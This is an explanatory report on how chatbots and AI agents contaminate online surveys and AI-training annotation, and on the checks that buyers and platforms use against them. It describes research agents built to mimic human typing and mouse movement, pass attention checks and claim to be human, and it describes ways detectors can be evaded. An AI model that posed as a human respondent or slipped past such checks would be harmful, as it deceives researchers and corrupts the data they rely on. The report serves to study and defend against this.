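Two more estimates help explain the spread. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) compared keystrokes with final answers for 928 Prolific participants and found that about 9 percent had submitted text they could not have typed. In a survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two thirds of some 800 Prolific participants said they had never used AI on open-ended questions, and under 10 percent said they did so very frequently.

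| Source | Share | What it counts | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 68% | Weekly ChatGPT users with at least one assisted submission | At least occasional |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 11–14% | Workers in a general survey who report ever using AI on a study | At least occasional |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 1% | Submissions with any material help from ChatGPT | Occasional and routine together |
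| Stanford Graduate School of Business | Under 10% | People who report very frequent use on open questions | Routine |
| Asher and colleagues | 9% | People whose answers came from outside the survey | Pasting, perhaps from another person |
| Xu and Malkin | 8% and 84% | People who pasted repeatedly or admitted AI use in one survey | Mostly pasting |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* | 33–35% | Summaries that a classifier judged AI-written | Pasting on a task that invites it |
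| Rilla and colleagues | 45% | People who copied or pasted, or tried to, on one page | None directly |

The last figure comes from a pilot study on Prolific, and Rilla and colleagues treat it only as a sign of possible AI use. One answer in their pilot began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people also paste their own text, and most of the pasted summaries in the 2023 Mechanical Turk study passed as human at the stricter setting.

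The 8 and 9 percent figures can be compared with the 1 percent because each person in those surveys made one submission per study. Differences in the tasks may explain most of the gap. Both surveys included open questions, while Sehgal and colleagues covered more than 127,000 studies, many of which may have asked for little or no writing. Asher and colleagues also counted text from any outside source, and the participants they flagged were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with someone else, so some may have had help from a person.

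Self-reports look too low. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI on a study, and 11 percent said yes. But about 63 percent of the survey's participants used ChatGPT weekly. If 68 percent of those had used it on a study, as the donors had, the answer should have been at least 43 percent. Embarrassment does not seem to explain much of the gap, because a list experiment with another 1,996 workers gave only 14 percent. In a list experiment, people say only how many statements on a list are true of them. Only some lists include the sensitive statement, so the difference between the average counts estimates how common it is without exposing anyone. The donors may have been unusually active, and people may forget one question they asked a chatbot two years ago.

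The concentration of AI use among a few workers matters more in small panels. A survey of 1,000 people will get close to the average mix of workers, but a developer may rely on 20 annotators for months. If 5 percent of workers are heavy users, a panel of 20 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one, and that person could supply thousands of labels. But if the developer can identify the heavy users, removing those few people would solve most of the problem.

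### Contractors who train AI with AI

There is no comparable count of AI use on AI training projects, only testimony that it happens often enough for managers to plan for it. Cox spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models, two of them through Mercor. Two of the three said companies had dismissed people for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" of people had been caught. That could still be a small share, since 1 percent of a project with 10,000 contractors is 100 people.

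Another contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they found no joy in the job and needed "a little boost". Mercor replied that it hires experts for their judgment and invests heavily in systems to detect misuse.

Internal instructions told reviewers how managers wanted them to detect AI use. Reviewers could not use AI, even for translation or grammar, or AI-text detectors, which the instructions described as unreliable. They had to judge the overall pattern of a worker's output instead of relying on one clue. The signs included repetitive wording, overused dashes and very fast completion. Reviewers were also told not to explain their suspicions to the worker, because workers who know the signs can hide them more easily. Withholding the explanation makes sense as a way to keep the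 signs useful, but it would leave a wrongly accused worker with little to rebut.

Most signs that a worker has used AI appear in written text. There is no such text to check when a contractor asks a chatbot which of two replies is better, waits a minute and selects the one it chose.

Bad working conditions can also lead workers to use AI. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through the data company Appen. They earned about 10 cents a post and had to check 40 an hour. Some posts dealt with politics or the floods that had devastated parts of Brazil. Workers under pressure and without adequate guidelines often turned to ChatGPT to classify them. Appen and Meta declined to answer Dias's questions about training and pay.

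Dias gives no figure for how many workers did this, and it is unclear from the account whether they copied ChatGPT's verdict or only used it to look for background. Either way, a stricter entry test would have done little good, because even a careful worker cannot check a claim about a flood in ninety seconds. A buyer who sets that pace is in effect encouraging workers to ask a chatbot. Clearer rules and more time per post would probably have reduced AI use more cheaply than finding and replacing the people who used it.

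### The dispute over survey agents

Most of the evidence on workers handing whole tasks to AI comes from surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model to show that full delegation was possible. Westwood gave the agent an invented age, income, education and home state, and a memory of its earlier answers. It imitated human reading times and mouse movements and typed one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention-check trials. When instructed to type 17 if human or the first five digits of pi if AI, it typed 17 every time.

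Westwood acknowledged that nobody knew precisely how much AI fraud was taking place. The press coverage was less restrained. 404 Media, for example, titled its article *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys Scientists Rely On*. Gordon, the Prolific researcher, told Retraction Watch that the attention was "a bit hyperbolic".

In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (February 2026), Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues extended the worry to online experiments. Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied in the same issue that AI contamination was real and substantial. Their evidence was an audit that used typing speed and pasting to identify AI on one platform.

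In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) responded to both Westwood's original paper and the audit. They objected that the argument did not distinguish between people who ask a chatbot for help, people who give an agent a link to one survey, and agents that operate on a platform without human involvement. Like Litman, they pointed out that Westwood's agent did not have to get past a platform's defences. An agent operating alone on Prolific or CloudResearch would have to build a believable history and keep its device and behaviour from looking suspicious across many studies. Rothschild and colleagues interpreted the audit's results as presumed assistance, and thought that routine quality checks would have removed some of it.

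The journal rejected the reply in May. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company. Westwood withheld the agent's code, and Prolific has not let outsiders examine the detector that Gordon and colleagues used to find low agent rates.

Rothschild and colleagues are right that an AI agent can complete a survey much more easily than it can stay on a platform undetected. But a trusted worker has already done the harder part by passing the identity check, taking the test and building up a record, and only has to give the agent the next task. In a gated market, the agent therefore needs an ability close to the one Westwood demonstrated for surveys, although the platform could still notice that the account had started to behave differently.

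Ordinary commercial agents complied less often. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked Gemini, Claude and Perplexity agents to take their drone survey a total of 270 times, and the agents finished it 63 times. Gemini refused every time. When the survey asked for human answers, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity completed seven of 30. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish. When an agent did complete the survey, it nearly always disclosed that it had used AI. Newer agents may behave differently, and Westwood's agent shows that a determined user can get a model to lie. Xu and Malkin believed that none of their human participants in summer 2025 had used an agent.

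### From failed tests to a number of agents

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, the largest transparent search for agents, found that 6 to 41 percent of respondents on seven platforms failed at least one of five tests. The researchers chose these tests from a longer list because agents often failed them and people rarely did. The tests measured typing patterns, hid instructions in invisible text that only software would read, asked questions that an AI could answer but most people could not, and used Google's reCAPTCHA. Of the 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4 percent failed. All the commercial agents failed when the researchers gave them simple instructions.

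A failure rate is still not a count of agents. If p is the share of agents, s the share of agents who fail and f the share of humans who fail, the overall failure rate is F = ps + (1 − p)f. The share of agents is therefore

p = (F − f)/(s − f).

The study measured F on each platform, but s and f have to come from other sources. The table shows how much the answer depends on s and f for Prolific, where 6 percent failed, and for a Mechanical Turk sample recruited through CloudResearch, where 41 percent failed.

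| Agents who fail | Humans who fail | Implied agents on Prolific | Implied agents on Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 40% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 7.6% | 81% |
| 100% | 6% | 0% | 37% |

People at home can look up answers or paste text, so they may fail more often than people with a research assistant nearby. According to the study, this could have raised the failure rates. On Mechanical Turk, 37 percent failed the typing test alone. If most humans there pasted from chatbots, as Xu and Malkin's results suggest, the platform could have had a 41 percent failure rate with few agents or none.

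*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) nevertheless treats the 6 to 41 percent as a measure of how far agents have penetrated the platforms. This overstates the evidence, especially for Prolific, whose rate was not statistically distinguishable from that of the people tested in person.

Undetected agents would push the estimate the other way. Independent experts who had not seen the tests built six agents to evade them, and all six failed. Agents did better when a person helped. With that help, ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, failed only 67 percent of the time, although a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed to this result. Another expert, who knew the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that the tests never caught.

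That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while human participants took about eight minutes and earned $1. The study argues that nobody would use such an agent to make money from surveys. Tchernichovski and Jacoby reply that AI costs are falling quickly, and a drop of 84 percent would bring the running cost down to $1.

Using an agent may already be profitable in well-paid annotation. The agent costs about $17 an hour to run, which is too much for a $1 survey but leaves $33 an hour on an annotation job that pays $50 an hour. The work and the checks would differ from those in surveys, and the worker would first have to learn about the checks. None of these studies looked for agents in expert annotation projects, so the low rates on the better survey panels are weak evidence about accounts that earn many times as much.

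## Checking the worker after admission

Entry gates screen workers before the paid work begins, so they cannot detect a worker who passes and later starts pasting answers from a chatbot. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) compared testing workers at the start of a labelling job, testing them regularly during it, and doing both. Doing both kept quality significantly higher than either alone, and warnings and bonuses tied to quality raised it further.

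Buyers and platforms have five main ways to check a worker they have already admitted.

| Check | Skill | Honest effort | Verified person | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden check questions | Yes | Yes, on average | No | No |
| Typing, pasting and mouse records | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Human reviewers | Yes | Partly | No | Barely |
| Repeated identity checks | No | No | Yes, at that moment | No |
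| Comparison with other workers | Partly | Yes | No | Partly, if the buyer also has a model's answers |

### Hidden check questions

A hidden check question has a known answer and looks like the rest of the work. Appen's *Quality Management* describes a typical system. Workers first take a quiz made up entirely of check questions, then work through pages of 5 to 10 items, one of which is a check question. If a worker's accuracy falls below the buyer's threshold, Appen removes them and has someone else redo their answers.

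With one check per page, 10 to 20 percent of the answers are to checks, which raises the price of each new answer by 11 to 25 percent. Somebody also has to write the checks, and Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 per job. If an expert on $60 an hour needs five minutes for each, 100 checks cost $500, which adds one cent per label to a job of 50,000 labels and $1 per label to a job of 500. Appen shows each check to a worker only once and stops the worker when none are left, so with 100 checks and ten items to a page, each worker can label at most about 900 new items.

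*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, calculates how many checks a buyer should use when workers estimate numbers, such as prices, and each tends to guess too high or too low. The buyer uses the checks to measure each worker's bias and correct for it. If a worker gives ℓ answers and k of them are on checks, the error in the final estimates is proportional to (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k). More checks measure the bias better but leave fewer answers for the real items. The best k is roughly the square root of ℓ, which is about 10 checks in 100 answers and 32 in 1,000.

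By that rule, Appen's fixed share is about right for someone who does 25 to 100 items and too high for someone who does thousands. But the rule assumes that workers never change, so a buyer who worries that a good worker will start putting in less effort, or that someone else will take over the account, has a reason to keep checking.

A buyer can use fewer checks by also scoring workers on how well they agree with each other on the real items. But when Liu and colleagues gave this method a wrong model of how workers err, it needed checks for almost half of all answers and still did worse than scoring workers on the checks alone.

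Workers can also learn to recognise the checks. A job has far fewer checks than ordinary items, so each check comes up more often, and workers who pool what they have seen can notice the repeats. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, simulated this using records from two real jobs. Workers who answered carefully only when they suspected a check could have saved half their time or more and still stayed above the usual threshold for removal. This result assumes that every worker took part. If only a tenth had pooled their information, they would have saved almost no time.

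Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues ran a live job in which they marked the questions that were likely to be checks. Workers spent longer on the marked questions but did not neglect the others, so overall quality rose. The workers knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more careful.

Chatbots are probably a bigger problem than collusion for check questions. If the check is about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a worker who pastes it into a good chatbot will pass. The buyer could instead use items that popular chatbots get wrong and a careful pharmacist gets right. But if chatbots err on 5 percent of items, an expert has to go through about 20 to find one, which costs $100 per check at the same rate of pay. The next model may also not make that mistake.

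### Typing, pasting and mouse records

A platform can also record how a worker produces an answer. Pasted text and frequent switching between browser tabs suggest a chatbot, and unusually direct mouse movements suggest an AI agent. These records are cheap to collect, but they don't measure skill, and a worker can avoid paste detection by retyping the chatbot's answer.

Researchers seldom know who actually used AI, so it is hard to check how accurate such records are. Xu and Malkin tried to solve this with a pilot in which they randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to use a chatbot or not. But the students behaved too differently from online workers for the results to carry over. For example, online workers often visited other websites during a survey, and the students did not. Recording also doesn't seem to deter people much. In the main study's consent form, Xu and Malkin disclosed that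 they would record what people typed and where they clicked, yet they still flagged most of the people in their basic Mechanical Turk survey.

Ordinary attention checks do not reliably detect AI agents. For *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built a test survey and had AI agents attempt it 600 times. The agents used three small, free language models that can run on a single desktop machine. In the runs that reached the end, the agents passed every attention check on the text and image pages. The 600 runs took about three hours in total, an average of 18 seconds each.

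The agents could answer questions about pictures without seeing them by reading the image descriptions that web pages normally include in their code. When the researchers removed the descriptions, accuracy on those questions fell to near chance. But an agent that could see the page recovered much of the lost accuracy, and blind people rely on the same descriptions. The results show that attention checks are useless against agents, but they don't show that agents would go unnoticed, because the test survey had no platform defences and did not track typing or mouse movements.

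Prolific tested several defences on 125 of its own participants and five AI agents. Each agent took the survey 25 times, and Prolific's engineers had designed one of the agents to avoid detection. Prolific reported these figures itself, in *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026).

| Method | Agents caught | People correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 100% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% |
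| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% |
| Questions AI can answer but most people can't | 47% | 69% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 85% |

People made an average of 85 mouse movements per page, and most agents made 6 to 10. But the test covered only five agents, and someone could build another that moves the mouse more. The test raised no false alarms among 125 people, though the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 percent.

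### Why many flags can be wrong

When cheating is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make a large share of a detector's flags wrong. Suppose workers used AI on 1 percent of 10,000 submissions, and a detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 0.6 percent of the rest. It flags 90 of the 100 assisted submissions and about 59 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 60 percent of its flags are correct.

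Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* reports that, in the company's own testing, its detectors caught 78.9 percent of AI responses and wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of genuine ones. It also reports that a flag is correct 98.7 percent of the time, but this can be true only if AI wrote a large share of the sample. The published figures imply that AI produced between 37 and 54 percent of the responses in the test, depending on which figures one uses.

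| Submissions with AI help | Flags that are right, 90% detector | Flags that are right, Prolific's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 12% |
| 1% | 60% | 57% |
| 10% | 94% | 94% |
| 40% | 99% | 99% |

By Prolific's own figures, fewer than 1 percent of its participants use AI assistance and its detector wrongly flags 0.6 percent of genuine submissions, so a large share of flags on an ordinary study could be mistakes. The company also reports that a January 2026 audit flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of participants. The detector should have flagged more even if nobody had used AI, so the audit must have used a stricter standard or counted something else.

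Counting flags per worker helps a great deal because some workers use AI far more often than others. In the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues examined, the heaviest 5 percent of users used it for roughly 5.5 percent of their submissions, compared with about 0.4 percent for everyone else. After 100 checked submissions, the 90 percent detector would have flagged a heavy user between five and six times on average and anyone else about once. If a platform with 1,000 workers investigated everyone with at least five flags at that point, it would find about 32 of the 50 heavy users and three other workers. After 500 submissions, a threshold of 15 flags would identify nearly all the heavy users and almost no one else.

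This works only if false alarms are spread at random, and some workers will set off the detector repeatedly for innocent reasons. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* mentions accessibility tools as one possible cause. Someone who drafts every answer in another program might trigger it on 10 percent of submissions, and would then look worse than the heaviest ChatGPT users. If 10 of the 1,000 workers did this, the list would grow from 35 people to about 45, with only innocent people added.

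### Reviewers and mistaken bans

Buyers often ask a person to review flagged work before they act on it. An expert reviewer can tell whether an answer is good, but can't reliably tell who or what wrote it. Xu and Malkin cite research in which people recognised AI-written text only slightly better than chance. If 60 percent of a detector's flags are correct and a reviewer is right 55 percent of the time, about 65 percent of the flags the reviewer upholds will be correct, but the reviewer will also clear almost half of the flagged answers that AI did write. For this reason, according to Cox, contractors' managers told reviewers to look for patterns across a worker's whole output.

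Reviewers can learn more by talking to the worker. For example, a pharmacist could explain on a call why the friendlier answer about warfarin is dangerous. A ten-minute call would cost about $17 if both people earn $50 an hour, or 17 cents per label when spread over 100 labels. The call is good evidence of skill, but a pharmacist who can explain the danger may still have let a chatbot do the labelling.

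A worker who earns $50 an hour for 15 hours a week and is banned by mistake loses $750 for each week it takes to correct the error. Business Insider has reported on an internal Scale AI list of nearly 1,000 contractors whom the company had mistakenly banned. Without the number of correct bans, the list doesn't give an error rate.

Prolific's guide *What are authenticity checks?* describes a more gradual process. A flag brings a warning, repeated flags can bring a temporary restriction, and staff review an account in detail before putting it on hold, but support staff can't lift or shorten a restriction. Prolific tells honest participants that they have very little to worry about because the checks wrongly flag only 0.6 percent of genuine submissions. Over 100 checked submissions, though, an honest worker has a 45 percent chance of at least one false flag.

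Prolific also advises researchers to decide separately whether to reject a submission, which withholds the pay and damages the worker's record, and whether to exclude it from the analysis. Researchers often treat these as one decision. Prolific's guide recommends paying for a submission but excluding it when researchers only suspect a problem. If the detector gives the submission its lowest rating, they can reject it after a brief manual review.

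In the example with 10,000 submissions, a buyer who paid for all 149 flagged submissions and discarded them would raise the cost of the remaining data by only 1.5 percent. That seems worth paying to avoid punishing 59 honest people. But workers who used AI also keep their money and their record, so the platform still needs to count flags and investigate workers who collect many.

### Paying for agreement

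A worker who clicks the better of two responses writes no text that the buyer can examine, and for many questions of preference the buyer has no known answer to check the choice against. Peer prediction needs neither, because it scores workers on how their answers relate to other people's.

The obvious version pays workers for agreeing with each other, but it is easy to cheat. If only 5 percent of comments are toxic, two workers who label everything "not toxic" without reading it will always agree. A better version, called correlated agreement, corrects for this in three steps:

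1. Choose a question that two workers both answered, and give the first worker a point if they agree.
2. Take the first worker's answer to that question and the second worker's answer to a different question, and subtract a point if those match.
3. Repeat this over many questions and average the results.

Two workers who always click "not toxic" gain a point for matching on the same question and lose it for matching on different questions, so they score zero. If two pharmacists, each 85 percent accurate, compare pairs of chatbot answers in which A is better half the time, they agree on the same question 74.5 percent of the time and match on different questions 50 percent of the time. They therefore score 0.245 on average, compared with zero for workers who click at random.

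But two workers who paste the same chatbot's choices always agree on the same question, and their answers to different questions match half the time. They score 0.5, twice the pharmacists' score. A buyer who used this method to set pay would reward people for using the same chatbot.

### Agreement that a chatbot cannot explain

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by having the buyer ask a chatbot the same questions. The buyer groups the questions by the chatbot's answer and calculates the score separately within each group. Where the chatbot chose A, workers who copied it also chose A every time, so their answers match as often on different questions as on the same one, and their score is zero. The pharmacists still score above zero because they tend to disagree with the chatbot on the same questions, the ones it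 got wrong.

The table gives the scores if the chatbot is also 85 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the pharmacists'.

| Pair of workers | Correlated agreement | After allowing for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Two pharmacists | 0.245 | 0.125 |
| A pharmacist and a worker who pastes | 0.245 | 0 |
| Two workers who paste | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two random clickers | 0 | 0 |

A pharmacist's score also depends on the other workers. If half of them paste, the pharmacist's average falls to about 0.06. A buyer should therefore compare workers within a job rather than apply a fixed pass mark.

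The method assumes the questions are similar and takes careful human judgment as the standard. To protect against every kind of cheating, it also needs the buyer's chatbot answers to account for nearly all the agreement among copied answers and nearly all the connection between copied answers and the truth. A weaker condition is enough if cheats answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. After allowing for the chatbot answers, two honest workers' answers must then have more in common than those of two cheats, or of a cheat and an honest worker.

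Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested these conditions on two collections of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, ordinary workers and experts from Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Five language models, including GPT-4, labelled the same items. The strict condition generally failed, because even two runs of the same model had more in common than a third run could explain. The weaker condition held as long as the buyer used the same model as the cheating workers.

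The researchers then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some guessed, and some gave the most common label 90 percent of the time. The results below are the probability that a genuine worker scores higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Labels | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | After allowing for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
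| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred AI answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The improvement is small for the social media comments but large for comparisons of AI answers, which are the kind of work that AI developers buy. The new method is also more dependable. In the worst tenth of trials on those comparisons, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, so it ranked cheats above genuine workers more often than not. The new method scored 0.77 or less in its worst tenth.

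A score of 0.85 still ranks the cheat above the genuine worker 15 percent of the time, which is too often to justify banning anyone on this evidence alone. Some of the "genuine" workers may also have been cheating, which would make the method look worse than it is. But the simulated cheats copied every answer, and the researchers don't claim that the method catches workers who form a view and then blend it with the chatbot's. The pharmacist who asks a chatbot and goes along with its reasons may be one of them.

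The buyer has to guess which model the cheats use, so the paper suggests trying several and keeping each worker's lowest score. Running a model is cheap, and labelling half the questions with it was usually enough to beat correlated agreement. The method also needs at least two people to answer the same question, which costs more. A buyer who normally wants one label per item could have a second person label a tenth of the items, which adds about 10 percent to the bill.

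Honest workers can also do badly. Someone who sincerely prefers friendly answers when most of the pool prefers brief ones will tend to disagree with the others and may score below zero. And if models become better than people at a task, the answers that people share with each other but not with the model may be mostly mistakes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues accept that their method could then reward the wrong workers.

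### Identity checks and personhood credentials

None of these methods shows who is using the account. To join Prolific, people record a live video selfie, which software matches to a government identity document, and the company later asks for new selfies at unannounced times. These checks work best against outright sales, because the original owner is no longer there to take the selfie. In the earlier example of an account sale, the platform needed a 17 percent chance per hour of detecting the new user, or 4 percent after a raise. If the new user fails every check, the platform would need to check every six hours of work on average, or every 25 hours after the raise.

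Rented accounts are harder to catch, since the owner can still take the selfie. More frequent checks make renting less convenient, but they also interrupt honest workers and collect more pictures of their faces and homes. A worker who joins five platforms may have to send a passport scan to each. If one scan leaks, the worker can get a new passport, but the photo will still show their face. Leaving a camera on throughout the job would catch more rentals but invade privacy much more, and it still wouldn't show a phone lying next to the keyboard.

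Personhood credentials would reveal less. An issuer, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential before giving them a digital one. The holder could then prove to a website that they are a distinct person without giving a name. This would make it much harder for one person to run 40 accounts, or to return under a new name after a ban. But the issuer would still have to examine documents or faces, and anyone it refused could lose access to work. The credential also wouldn't show that its holder is a pharmacist, and people could lend or sell their credentials, much as they now do with accounts.

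### A person at the keyboard

Some tests check only that a human is present. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*, Bleeker and Gotsch (2025) hid a number in a video of black and white dots. The number has the same texture as the background and is visible only because the two move differently. In an online survey, 181 of 182 people typed the right number, taking an average of 10.7 seconds. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every time, even after the researchers explained the trick. Newer agents may well pass, since both models are more than a year old and Bleeker and Gotsch acknowledge that a specialised program might find the number.

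Even a test that no AI could pass would show only that the right person was at the keyboard, not that the person made the judgment. A pharmacist can take the selfie, type the hidden number, then ask a chatbot which answer is better and click on its choice. An agent could also do all the work and alert its owner whenever a test appeared.

The surest way to know that a judgment is the worker's own is to watch them make it in a room without a phone or internet connection. Panda and colleagues ask whether some surveys should return to in-person methods despite the expense. That may be reasonable for a human baseline. Ten experts at $100 an hour cost $8,000 for an eight-hour day, and spending $1,000 on a room and a supervisor would add an eighth to the bill. For 10,000 labels at ten cents each, the same $1,000 would double the bill.
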